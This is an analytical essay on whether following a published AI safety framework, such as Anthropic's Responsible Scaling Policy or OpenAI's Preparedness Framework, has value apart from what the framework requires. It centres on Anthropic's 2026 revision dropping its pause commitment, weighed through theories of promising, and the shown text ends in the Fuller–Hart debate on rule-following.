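# Whether following a published AI safety framework has value apart from what the framework requires

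## AI safety frameworks and what it means to follow one

An AI safety framework is a document in which a company that builds advanced AI models sets out how it will manage catastrophic risks from them. The company names abilities that would make a model dangerous, such as the ability to help an amateur build a biological weapon. It describes how it will test for those abilities and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic's framework is the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework and Google's is the Frontier Safety Framework. Each company wrote its own framework and can change it.

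A company may fail to follow its AI safety framework, or it may follow the framework fully and find that this was not enough. A breach can draw criticism even when it makes no model more dangerous, which suggests that people see some value in following the framework apart from the safeguards in it. It isn't obvious that they are right, because following a weak framework exactly may achieve nothing beyond a record of compliance.

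### What a framework contains

Capability thresholds, the core of a framework, are levels of dangerous ability at which the company must strengthen its safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels, High and Critical, in each of three areas (biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement). In biology, a model reaches High if it gives a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat. It reaches Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the whole process without a person when connected to the right equipment. The harms OpenAI has in mind are the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

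To find out whether a model has reached a threshold, OpenAI runs automated tests and treats certain scores, chosen in advance, as warning signs. It can follow these with slower work such as laboratory studies or expert red-teaming (deliberate attempts to draw out dangerous behaviour). Staff report the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, which applies "holistic judgment" to all the evidence rather than relying on the scores alone. The committee recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. A model that reaches the High threshold needs safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk before release. If a model reaches the Critical threshold, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

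Frameworks also include conditions for relaxing them. OpenAI's framework allows it to lower its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable protections. To do so, OpenAI must publicly acknowledge the change, keep its protections stronger than the rival's, and avoid meaningfully raising the overall risk.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) commits the company to both safeguards and purely procedural steps. For models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic says it will "maintain or improve on our ASL-3 protections", which include classifiers (separate models that screen for dangerous exchanges), access controls and security measures. It also says it will "publish a Risk Report every 3-6 months", assessing the dangers its models pose and the protections in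 place. Removing the classifiers would immediately make misuse easier, whereas publishing a report a week late would not change what the models can do, though outsiders might learn of a problem a week later than they should have.

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, approve each risk report and propose changes to the policy. The board decides on those changes in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the directors. Anthropic must publish the new text, with a log of what changed, by the day it takes effect.

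### From 2023 to late 2026

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, gave an early definition of a responsible scaling policy, which the introductory site AISafety.info quotes. Under this definition, the policy specifies what level of capability a developer can handle safely with its current protections, and when it would be too dangerous to continue without better ones. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), from ASL-1 for systems with no meaningful catastrophic risk, such as a chess program, up to ASL-3 for systems that substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse or show some low-level autonomy. It left ASL-4 and above undefined.

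OpenAI followed in December 2023. Anthropic's aim, according to its *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), was to turn high-level safety concepts into practical guidelines for fast-moving organisations and to show that these could work as standards. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, counts eleven companies that had followed Anthropic's example by March 2026. By then, lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union had also drawn on the frameworks. Some companies now keep a separate document for their legal duties. OpenAI (2026) published one, the Frontier Governance Framework, in May and kept the Preparedness Framework as the basis of its own practice.

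The highest thresholds were hypothetical in the early years, but companies began to reach them during 2026. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, an unreleased model. It paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. By 1 September, the date of its *Path to Astra*, OpenAI had concluded that Astra was its first model to meet the threshold.

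By then, OpenAI's practice had gone beyond its written framework. The company had stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, and it wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it needed an approach extending beyond the current Preparedness Framework. In late September it was still working on a framework to codify the new practices, according to its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. By November a model had to pass a safety review before each new stage of development or deployment, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Google, by contrast, revised its framework first. In September it added "tracked" capability levels below its critical ones and raised the security requirements for three types of dangerous capability, as Rijo (2026) reported in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types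 of dangerous AI*. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), from October, includes assessments against both sets of levels.

Even a numerical threshold can need a good deal of interpretation. Under one of its two tests, Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is met if the company observes or expects AI progress at double the normal rate and automation is a plausible cause. Doubling means two years of progress in one. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold in a normal year, effective scale grows 3 × 3 = 9 times in that year, and 9 × 9 = 81 times (not 18) in a year at the doubled rate. In November 2026 Anthropic determined that it had met this threshold. According to a passage quoted in Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), it based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on anything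 it had observed in current models. A day earlier it had written, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model did not meet the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also records a disagreement about the recent past. METR accepted that the models of mid-July posed little catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed an early-warning threshold.

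Critics have long said that the contents of these documents are weak. Risk managers in older industries start by defining acceptable risk as a probability. American nuclear regulators, for example, expect a reactor design to keep the chance of core damage below about one in 10,000 per year. AI frameworks mostly name dangerous abilities instead, and leave open how likely a catastrophe would be even if the company did everything on its list. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticizes, among other things, a vague threshold for High cyber capability and a lack of detail about the tests. AISafety.info records the objection that such a policy is only a promissory note. Anthropic concedes part of this, writing that it cannot yet give highly specific detail on which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. If the critics are right, a company can follow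 its framework perfectly and leave the danger roughly where it was, so any value in following it must come from something other than the safeguards.

### Adherence, substance and adequacy

In this report, adherence means that a company does what its own published framework requires, when the framework requires it. Substance means what the framework requires: its thresholds, tests, safeguards and conditions for stopping. Adequacy means that this substance would keep risk at an acceptable level if the company followed it. An auditor can often check adherence by comparing the company's conduct with the document, but checking adequacy requires knowing how dangerous the models are.

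A list on Anthropic's policy page (Anthropic, 2026) shows that following a framework's rules is different from testing a model well. In October 2024 the company reviewed its first year under the RSP and described where it had not met the policy's exact requirements. It had finished one round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline. Staff had used the extra days to get better at drawing out the model's abilities, so the delay probably improved the tests. Anthropic then extended the interval to six months. Some evaluations had also lacked basic techniques, such as prompting the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts, which can make a model look less capable than it is. An auditor who checked only the dates would have caught the late tests but missed the weak ones. Anthropic judged that all these lapses posed minimal risk, but outsiders had little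 means of checking.

Whether a framework is adequate is a separate question from whether a company follows it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opened by ruling out training or deploying models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep risk "below acceptable levels". The February 2026 revision removed that language, and the policy now lists Anthropic's own plans alongside what the whole industry would have to do to keep catastrophic risk reliably low. Anthropic does not commit to following the industry list if other companies do not. It could therefore carry out all its own plans while the risk stayed high. To allow for this, it has committed to acknowledging in its risk reports when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms.

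### Four ways adherence could matter

Following a framework has independent value if doing so is worth something beyond what the framework requires, even when those requirements are weak. That value could come from four sources.

A company may owe it to other people to follow the safety framework it publishes. By publishing the framework, the company tells employees, customers, lawmakers and rivals what it will do, and some of them make decisions on that basis. If the framework amounts to a promise, breaking it wrongs those people whether or not any model becomes more dangerous.

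A more ambitious claim is that following a framework is good in itself. On this view, an organisation does something valuable when it acts consistently on its stated rules, much as one might think it good in itself for a court to treat like cases alike. The claim has to hold even where nobody relied on the framework and nobody is better off because the organisation followed it.

Adherence may also have evidential value. Outsiders can see whether a company published its report on time, but not how carefully it handles a dangerous model. A company that keeps small commitments that are easy to check may be more likely to keep large ones that are hard to check. A breach is also evidence about the company's competence and honesty, and can count against it.

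Finally, following a framework may lead to better decisions. Anthropic wrote in 2024 that clear commitments help to prevent production pressures from relaxing standards, even if the thresholds are somewhat crude or arbitrary. It also found that putting the policy into practice raised questions and projects that might otherwise have gone undiscussed. The current RSP calls part of this a forcing function, meaning a public goal or rule that makes an organisation do work it would otherwise postpone. One such goal, described in Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, was to build by January 2027 an internal method for finding ways past its classifiers that would match the combined efforts of all the participants in its bug bounty. Anthropic reported success in October 2026. This is consistent with a forcing function, but the date alone does not show that the public goal sped up the work,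 and Anthropic graded the result itself.

Three cases show that these claims are different. Suppose a company follows its framework fully and no outsider ever finds out. It has still met its obligation and acted consistently, and the rules may have improved its decisions, but outsiders have learned nothing about it. Now suppose the company would have behaved the same way without a framework. Then the framework had no effect on its behavior, but outsiders may still learn something from its good record. Finally, if everyone with a claim on the company's promise released it from that promise, the obligation would end, but the other three kinds of value would remain.

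### Five companies

Imagine five companies whose models are equally capable.

| Company | Published framework | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Strong keeper | Demanding | Everything the framework requires |
| Strong breaker | Demanding | Skips one important safeguard |
| Weak keeper | Undemanding | Everything the framework requires, and little more |
| Weak breaker | Undemanding | Misses a requirement that did little for safety |
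| Company without a framework | None | The same tests and safeguards as the strong keeper |

Comparing the strong keeper with the strong breaker does not show whether adherence has value of its own. The strong breaker is more dangerous, but it has left out a safeguard that worked, and that may explain the whole difference. Comparing the strong keeper with the weak keeper does not show it either. Both follow their frameworks, so any difference between them comes from what the frameworks require.

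A better comparison is between a company that follows a weak framework and one that breaks a weak framework. Their frameworks do little about the risk, so the breach makes little difference to safety, and anyone who still thinks the second company is worse must object to the breach itself. They might object because the company went back on its word, because a company that is careless with an easy requirement may be careless with harder ones, or because staff who have seen one rule ignored will ignore the next. But much depends on why the breach happened. A company that ran its tests three days late in order to run them better and a company that forgot about them have broken the same rule, and a count of breaches would treat them alike, but only the forgetful company gives an observer much cause for alarm.

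The strong keeper and the company without a framework run the same tests and use the same safeguards, so today their models are equally safe. The company without a framework has broken no promise, and its conduct may be just as regular. But outsiders have no text that would let them predict its behaviour and notice when it changes, and the company may lack a barrier against changing course when a competitor gets ahead. This comparison supports the view that adherence matters as evidence and as a cause more than the view that it is owed or good in itself. It does not test adherence alone, because it mixes the effect of following a framework with the effect of having one.

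A purer test compares two companies that act identically but made different commitments beforehand. Both finish their evaluations three months and three days after the previous round. One had committed to evaluations every three months, the other every six. Their models and tests are the same, but only the first company is in breach. Something close to this happened within Anthropic, since the delay that broke its first policy would have complied with the interval it adopted in October 2024. If the first company has done anything worse than the second, it can only be because it did not do what it said it would. To say that following a framework has independent value is to say that this failure matters in itself. Many readers will feel a small difference between the companies, and a larger one if the first said nothing about the delay or if somebody had planned around the date.

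The strong breaker may skip one demanding safeguard out of ten and still do far more for safety than the weak keeper, which has a perfect record. Ranking companies by adherence alone would put these two in the wrong order, and companies that knew they were ranked this way would have a reason to promise less. Anthropic said it lengthened its testing interval to avoid rushed and poorer tests. That is a respectable reason, but the change also made a future breach less likely without requiring the company to test any faster.

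### A framework with nothing in it

The weakest possible framework would consist of one sentence: "We will act as we judge best." A company could break it only by acting against its own judgement, for example if its executives concluded that a launch was too dangerous and went ahead anyway. Outsiders could not easily prove that this had happened, and the executives could usually convince themselves that the launch was best all things considered.

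Following this framework has almost no value of any of the four kinds. A promise to do whatever one decides to do gives other people nothing to rely on. Nearly every pattern of behaviour fits the sentence, including an erratic one, so there is no consistency to admire. It cannot improve a decision, because it takes no option off the table. The failure as evidence is easy to put in a formula. An observer who wonders whether a company is careful or careless should update on its adherence as follows:

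odds of careful after = odds of careful before × P(adheres | careful) ÷ P(adheres | careless)

Careful and careless companies would both appear to follow the empty framework practically every time. The ratio of the two rates is about 1, so seeing a company follow the framework barely changes an observer's estimate of whether that company is careful.

The sentence lacks content, in the sense that it rules out nothing the company might want to do. Adherence to a framework can have value only if the framework has some content, but that content does not have to be good. Suppose a framework's only requirement is to publish a report on the first Monday of every month, with no rule about what the report contains. This would do almost nothing for safety, but the company could break the requirement, and everyone would know the next day. That is enough for people to rely on the requirement and for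 observers to learn a little from whether the company meets it.

Real frameworks fall somewhere between a statement that requires nothing and a strict set of rules. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi called version 3.0 "a plan of action, not a set of commitments" and argued that, because Anthropic can change the contents at any time, the central principle is trust. This is fair for parts of the current policy. Anthropic describes its roadmap goals as "not hard commitments", and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee, makes the judgement calls on how to interpret the policy. OpenAI's "holistic judgment" leaves similar discretion. But Anthropic could plainly violate other parts of its policy, for example by breaking the clause on its ASL-3 protections or letting seven months pass without a risk report. A framework can also leave a decision to discretion and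 still require steps that staff could fail to take. OpenAI's committee may weigh the evidence as it sees fit, but staff have to run the tests and send it the report.

The power to revise is harder to deal with. If a company could privately rewrite any clause whenever it became inconvenient, ten pages of strict rules would rule out no more than the single sentence does. Anthropic's revision clause partly prevents this. To drop the ASL-3 protections, the company would have to break the policy, openly or in secret, or get the board's approval and publish the change. But the policy sets no waiting period, so a new version can take effect the day it is published. At its weakest, then, the policy commits the company to publishing any loosening of the rules. That would not stop a determined company, but it would leave a dated record of what it changed.

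## Whether a published framework is a promise that must be kept

Anthropic made its most extensive revision to its Responsible Scaling Policy on 24 February 2026, when it replaced version 2.2 with version 3.0 and dropped its commitment to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models. The board approved the change and the company published it, as the policy required. Many people still accused Anthropic of breaking a promise. If they were right, a company can owe it to others to follow its framework, even when the framework does little for safety.

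The argument for such an obligation has three premises:

1. By publishing a framework, a company invites other people to rely on it.
2. A company that invites reliance takes on an obligation to the people who accept the invitation.
3. The obligation holds even when the promised act is no longer the best thing to do.

Without the third premise, the promise would make no difference, because the company would have to follow its framework only when that was the best course anyway.

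### Two accounts of why promises bind

In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon bases the obligation to keep a promise on the value of assurance, since people want to be able to count on what others will do. Suppose Ana deliberately leads Ben to expect a lift to the airport. She knows he wants to be sure of it, she means to make him sure, and both of them understand this. On Scanlon's principle, Ana must then drive him unless he releases her or she has some special justification. This holds even if Ben has not turned down another lift, because she gave him the assurance he wanted.

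Scanlon also describes weaker duties that apply where nobody has promised anything. People must take care not to create false expectations that others will act on to their detriment. Someone who has created such an expectation must take reasonable steps to prevent the loss, and a timely warning may be enough. A company whose framework is not a promise may therefore owe people a warning before it departs from it.

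David Owens, in *Shaping the Normative Landscape* (2012), gives a rival account in which a promise gives authority to the person who receives it. Once Ana has promised to drive Ben, only Ben can decide to release her. He has this authority even if he never believed she would turn up.

The two accounts differ over people like the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes as writing that he would probably feel betrayed if he had ever had the faintest credence in Anthropic's policy. On Scanlon's account, Yudkowsky has little to complain of, since nobody convinced him that Anthropic would keep to the policy. On Owens's account, his disbelief is irrelevant, but he would have to show that Anthropic gave him a say in whether it kept to the policy, and the policy gave that say to Anthropic's own board. A framework that its author can revise therefore looks like a poor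 sort of promise on Owens's account, while on Scanlon's much depends on what the company led people to expect, even if the framework allows revision.

### What changed in February 2026

In the first version of the policy, from 2023, Anthropic wrote that if it could not meet its own safety procedures, "we commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models". PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes another, less direct passage, in which the system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training".

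Anthropic's policy always allowed an exception to its commitments. According to Williams and Freund, the original exception covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. The second version of the policy also let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections, because the extra risk from Anthropic would then be small. Anthropic would have to acknowledge the overall level of risk, including from its own models, and invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government. Williams and Freund conclude that all the old commitments were conditional in principle, although the condition was in a footnote.

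Their comparison of the two versions shows how much Anthropic took out:

| Subject | Before | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Anthropic implies that it will stop if it cannot keep risk acceptable | Anthropic removes this language |
| Later capability levels | Anthropic specifies safeguards two levels ahead | Anthropic specifies safeguards for the next level only |
| Security against theft by states | Anthropic commits to it | Anthropic recommends it to the whole industry |
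| Automated AI research | Anthropic must make a written case that it has reduced the risk to acceptable levels | Anthropic pursues its own roadmap goals and recommends a "strong argument" to the industry |

Version 3.0 added the risk reports, which also cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally, and the roadmap of safety goals. If Anthropic decides to go ahead partly because its models add little to the risk that rivals already pose, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. Anthropic also promised to make a significant effort to match any rival's more effective safeguards where it could do so at a similar cost. It withdrew assurances about the future but did not lower any protection already in place.

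Anthropic gave three reasons. Its tests often could not show whether a model had passed a threshold, which made it hard to persuade anyone else to act. The political climate had turned against regulation. And the safeguards needed at higher levels might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. Anthropic considered defining those safeguards in a way that made compliance easy, but rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy. Version 3.0 also argues that if careful developers pause while others go ahead, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace.

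Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, denied that this was a U-turn. But Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, called the move away from implied commitments to pause the biggest change in the new version, though Anthropic's announcement does not contain the word "pause".

### What people had been led to expect

A document with a revision clause invites only modest reliance by itself, but Anthropic's staff went well beyond the document in what they said. In 2023 a critic complained that the policy did not make clear when the company would pause. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic must not have read it. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them to the mast, a reference to Ulysses, who had his crew tie him up so that he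 could not steer towards the Sirens.

After version 3.0 appeared, Hubinger answered that he had described where the text drew its lines and had never said that the lines could not move. That is a fair reading of his words taken alone, but the critic wanted to know when Anthropic would really stop, and a text that Anthropic could rewrite did not settle that. Drake Thomas, another employee, conceded more in an exchange that Mowshowitz reproduces. He wrote that much of the first version, and many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024, had made the commitments look far more ironclad than they turned out to be. He called this "pretty poor judgement" and counted himself among those at fault. Karnofsky also accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression.

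None of this shows that the staff were insincere. Hubinger had publicly predicted a substantial chance that the commitments would one day force a pause, which suggests he did not think the policy was empty. But under Scanlon's principle, someone who sincerely assures another person of something and later changes their mind still has an obligation to that person.

So the first premise holds for Anthropic, largely because of what its employees said in conversation and online. It would be harder to defend for a company that published a framework and said little else about it.

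### Who the promise was made to

An obligation to keep a promise is owed to someone. Four groups could claim that a published framework creates such an obligation to them, and some of their claims are stronger than others.

Employees have the strongest claim to have relied on the framework. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher who questioned Anthropic publicly after the change, accused the company of using the commitments to recruit people worried about safety. Thomas agreed that the policy had played some role, though he thought that talk of not pushing the frontier of AI capabilities had mattered more. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, another employee, kept a written list of events that would make him resign. In the LessWrong thread *These investors were Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried*, he gave "severe or willful violation of our RSP" as one of them, which is a very clear case of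 someone arranging their conduct around a framework. But employees also had notice of the change. Thomas recalled that staff could widely see early discussion of something like version 3.0 from January 2025, and drafts close to the final text for at least three months before its release. This may satisfy Scanlon's duty to warn, at least towards people who could still change their plans, but it does less for someone who turned down another career in 2023.

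How strong a claim governments have to see the policy kept depends on what they gave up for it. Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that Anthropic had promoted voluntary commitments when governments had more appetite for strict regulation. If lawmakers held back as a result, they gave up regulation in exchange for an assurance that Anthropic then withdrew. Thomas argued instead that the company was trying out the commitments so that lawmakers could later adopt the ones that worked, and that even a failed trial prevents a bad law. Neither named a lawmaker who had held back because of the policy.

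Rival companies have a weaker complaint. Anthropic hoped that its example would lead them to make similar commitments, and several did publish frameworks. But the exception applied only if they did not match Anthropic's safeguards, so they could have held Anthropic to its commitment by matching them. They would also have gained commercially if Anthropic had paused, so they are unlikely to feel wronged that it did not.

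The public has by far the most at stake, yet it is doubtful that Anthropic promised the public anything, since most people had never heard of the policy. If a man promises his neighbour that he will look after her elderly mother, he has made the promise to the neighbour, though the mother benefits. Similarly, the public may be the intended beneficiary of promises that Anthropic made to smaller groups. Who received a promise matters because only the recipient can waive it, and the public has no means of doing so. Anthropic's board could not waive a promise on the public's behalf, because a promisor cannot release itself. The Long-Term Benefit Trust could more plausibly act for the public, but Anthropic created the Trust, and Mowshowitz sees little reason to have much confidence in it.

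Outsiders who worked on AI safety fall between these groups. Some of them planned around the policy. Habryka recalls people who worried less about the theft of powerful models because Anthropic had committed to strong security, and Mowshowitz also says that people relied on Anthropic's promises. Karnofsky thought there was probably some truth in such claims, but was surprised to have seen so few specifics about who had promised what and who had made important plans as a result. Asking for specifics is reasonable, because the public record contains many assurances but little evidence that people relied on them. On Scanlon's account, the assurance is enough to create an obligation, so Karnofsky's point bears mostly on how much harm the change did and what Anthropic might have to make good.

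### Whether a right to revise cancels the promise

Anthropic's simplest defence is that it always reserved the right to change the policy. Hatfield-Dodds put the point sharply. Updating a policy and violating it are different acts, in his view, and version 3.0 was an update. He gave examples of what would count as a serious violation of the new version:

- going ahead on the ground that rivals are just as dangerous, without the approval of the board and the Trust
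- breaking the commitments on pausing and safeguards that still apply when Anthropic is in the lead
- putting knowingly misleading statements in a risk report
- redacting too much from the copies that outside reviewers see
- retaliating against an employee who reports a breach.

A company that revises its policy openly gives people a chance to object and to plan, which they wouldn't have if it violated the policy secretly. Mowshowitz grants this much. He thanked Anthropic for announcing the change in advance, which he thought showed more integrity than silently breaking the commitments later.

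But the distinction protects Anthropic less than it first appears to. A revisable clause assures people only that the company will follow it until it decides otherwise. Lawyers call a contractual promise illusory when the person making it keeps complete freedom to withdraw. Anthropic's staff had been saying that the policy made firm commitments. The company cannot say that about the pause and also say that the pause was always open to withdrawal, which would mean that nobody was entitled to rely on it.

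A shop that advertises refunds within 30 days can take down the sign tomorrow. Tomorrow's customers will have no complaint, but someone who bought a coat today still has 30 days to return it, because she has already paid. The people who joined Anthropic, defended it or argued for voluntary commitments because of the 2023 policy are like the customer with the coat. A right to revise covers the company's future dealings with people who know the new terms, but it does not obviously extend to people who had already given the company what it wanted in exchange for the old ones. The company could reply that the sign said "terms may change, including for past purchases", but that is not a good reply when the staff had been telling customers that the refund was guaranteed.

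Version 2.2 included an exception in case reckless competitors raced ahead, but to use it Anthropic would have to acknowledge the danger and press the government to act. In February 2026 the company changed the policy instead of invoking the exception. If Anthropic could always do that, there was little reason to write an exception with conditions attached. Karnofsky preferred an early, principled revision because he expected that invoking the exception would alarm nobody and would teach other companies that they could scrap such commitments as soon as they became inconvenient. Williams and Freund also preferred open revision. They thought using the exception would tempt Anthropic to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot.

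Karnofsky also rejected the idea that Anthropic could revise the policy whenever it liked, since he had begun pushing for the new version in February 2025 and needed a year of work to get it. This is good evidence that the policy was hard to change from inside the company. But that difficulty gave outsiders no say in the outcome, and on Owens's account a commitment is a promise only if it gives such a say to the people it is made to.

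The revision clause therefore defeats the claim that Anthropic breached its policy, and it makes it hard to read the written policy alone as a promise to pause regardless of what happened. It does not resolve the complaint about the impression that Anthropic gave and left uncorrected. Hatfield-Dodds's list of reasons to resign included misleading the public about the policy, and a commenter pointed out to him that letting a widespread misunderstanding stand could count as that. Mowshowitz writes, "If your commitment is conditional on the actions of others, you should say that," and companies can easily avoid the problem by stating the condition where nobody will miss it.

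### When keeping the promise looks like a mistake

In 1930 the philosopher W. D. Ross tested the third premise with numbers. He imagined a case in which keeping a promise to one person would produce 1,000 units of good and breaking it would produce 1,001 units for someone else. Ross denied that the one extra unit would make it right to break the promise, though a much larger gain might. On this view, a person may break a promise only when the gain outweighs the promise itself.

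Karnofsky argues that people should judge a revision to a safety framework by whether it improves the policy, without a strong presumption that loosening a commitment is bad in itself. He would still make revisions somewhat difficult, so that companies can't easily change good policies for bad reasons. He had also come to think that Anthropic's old commitments distorted its safety work. If he is right about the merits of the change, insisting on the old text would have meant holding the company to a mistake. Karnofsky was not at Anthropic when it made the commitments, and even Habryka, a severe critic of the company, found his statements consistent over the years. He mostly denies that Anthropic promised to pause, so he does not need to argue that promises in general matter little.

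Anthropic's argument about competition goes further, because it implies that a pause would do harm. A promise to do something seriously wrong, such as murder, does not bind, but a pause in training is clearly not wrong in that way. The alleged harm comes entirely from what other companies would do during the pause, and Anthropic had a commercial interest in believing that it would be large. Anthropic had also foreseen the danger, since every version of the policy contained some exception for reckless competitors, and a foreseen obstacle is a weak excuse for breaking a promise. Ó hÉigeartaigh observed that the whole point of a commitment is that people can rely on it when the environment is unfavourable.

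Still, breaking a promise can be the right decision even when the excuse for it is weak. Suppose a man carelessly promises his bicycle to two friends for the same afternoon. He has to disappoint one of them, and it may be clear which, but he still owes that friend an apology and perhaps the bus fare. Habryka sees Anthropic in roughly this way. He called the old policy "obviously unworkable" and thought it should never have been published. In his view, Anthropic was right to abandon it but should still be held accountable for breaking its promises. He does think Anthropic should stop scaling and campaign for a general pause, but he considers stopping because of the policy a strange way to reach that outcome.

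Mowshowitz makes the same division. He charges that Anthropic broke important promises that people had relied on and made future trust and coordination harder, both between AI companies and with governments. Yet he remarks that "essentially no one", including those who thought Anthropic should pause for other reasons, wanted it to keep its old commitments "purely because they said so" if that led to a pause that made no sense.

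This is a large concession. The remark is one blogger's impression of an online argument, but he quotes both sides at length and is himself critical of the change. If even the critics would not have made that sacrifice to keep the promise, then few people believe that following a framework has enough value of its own to decide the most important case it is meant to govern. The critics want Anthropic to be penalized for having made a bad promise. Habryka adds that holding promise-breakers accountable is easy to justify by its consequences. Presumably he means that people who are penalized for broken promises make fewer careless ones, and that others can then trust the promises they hear. But if that were the only reason, the value would lie in deterrence and trust, and the broken promise would not matter in itself.

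This concession has limits, because an obligation that loses to a stronger consideration is still an obligation, as in the bicycle example. Mowshowitz's remark also concerns a pause that makes no sense, whereas many of a framework's requirements remain sensible and merely become inconvenient. A company that has promised a risk report by a certain date should usually write it, even if its staff would rather work on something slightly more useful. So the third premise holds for requirements that are easy to meet and fails for very demanding ones. In the demanding cases, both sides appeal to the need to avoid catastrophe, and the promise has little influence on the answer. This is awkward for the argument, because people wanted a promise from Anthropic mainly for those cases.

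A developer that justifiably breaks a promise also has things to do afterwards. Anthropic explained its reasons at length, and some of its employees admitted fault. Williams and Freund think that the risk reports and the roadmap help to compensate for the lost commitment. These documents may well do so for safety as a whole, but they are less suited to compensating particular people, since someone who took a job because of the pause commitment gets the same published reports as everyone else.

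### A pause that nobody was promised

Anthropic continued to face the accusation through the rest of 2026. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, recounts that in October the critic Nathan Calvin included the abandoned commitments in a list of complaints against the company, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied to the list at length. In November *The MisAnthropic Statement*, whose signatories include Steven Pinker and Judea Pearl, charged that Anthropic had "quietly weakened its safety pledges". The word "quietly" is unfair, because Anthropic announced the revision on its website and Karnofsky defended it at length in public, although the announcement could have been plainer about the pause.

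On 30 November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* adds that the company would delay training its latest model by at least six weeks. Amodei (2026) announced these steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, but still called stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable. He also wrote that he believed AI could be built safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop".

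In April, Mowshowitz had promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at a serious disadvantage to itself. It is debatable whether the six-week delay meets that condition. The delay does show that a company may slow down without having committed to it, which weakens the claim that dropping the commitment made slowing down unlikely. But nobody outside Anthropic had a right to the delay, and nobody would be wronged if the company ended it early because a competitor was catching up. Under the old policy, some people could at least have said that Anthropic owed them an explanation.

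Amodei hopes to formalise the new steps over time. If Anthropic writes them into a policy that it can again revise, readers who remember February 2026 will probably rely on them less than they did on the first version. By Scanlon's test, Anthropic would then owe those readers less, because it would have assured them of less. A company can therefore reduce its future obligations by disappointing people once, which is a reason not to base the whole value of following a framework on what others have been led to expect.

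## Whether consistent rule-following is good in itself

If following a framework always matters, it must matter for a reason that doesn't depend on what a company has led people to expect. Consistency is the obvious candidate. Most people think a judge should apply the same rule to everyone, even if it's a poor rule. Legal philosophers have argued since the 1950s about whether this consistency is morally good or merely makes a legal system work.

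### The dispute over the morality of law

In *The Morality of Law* (1964), the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller told the story of a king named Rex, who sets out to reform his country's laws and fails in eight ways. Rex first decides every dispute separately, without any rules. Then he writes a code and keeps it secret, and when he finally publishes one, nobody can understand it. Fuller drew one requirement from each failure:

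1. Lawmakers lay down general rules.
2. They publish the rules.
3. The rules apply to future conduct, not past conduct.
4. People can understand the rules.
5. The rules do not contradict each other.
6. The rules do not demand the impossible.
7. The rules stay constant enough for people to plan around them.
8. Officials do what the rules say.

Fuller called these eight principles the internal morality of law, and held that a system that fails completely on any one of them is not a legal system. He justified the word "morality" by appealing to reciprocity. A government that publishes clear rules tells citizens, in effect, that it will judge them by those rules and no others. It treats them as responsible people who can understand a rule and decide to obey it, which a government does not do when it punishes someone under a secret rule.

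H. L. A. Hart, an Oxford philosopher and Fuller's main opponent, replied in a 1965 review that Fuller had confused morality with efficiency. Poisoning has principles too, such as avoiding any poison that makes the victim vomit. Following these principles makes a poisoner more effective, but nobody would call them a morality of poisoning. In Hart's view, Fuller had described how to govern people effectively by rules, for good ends or bad.

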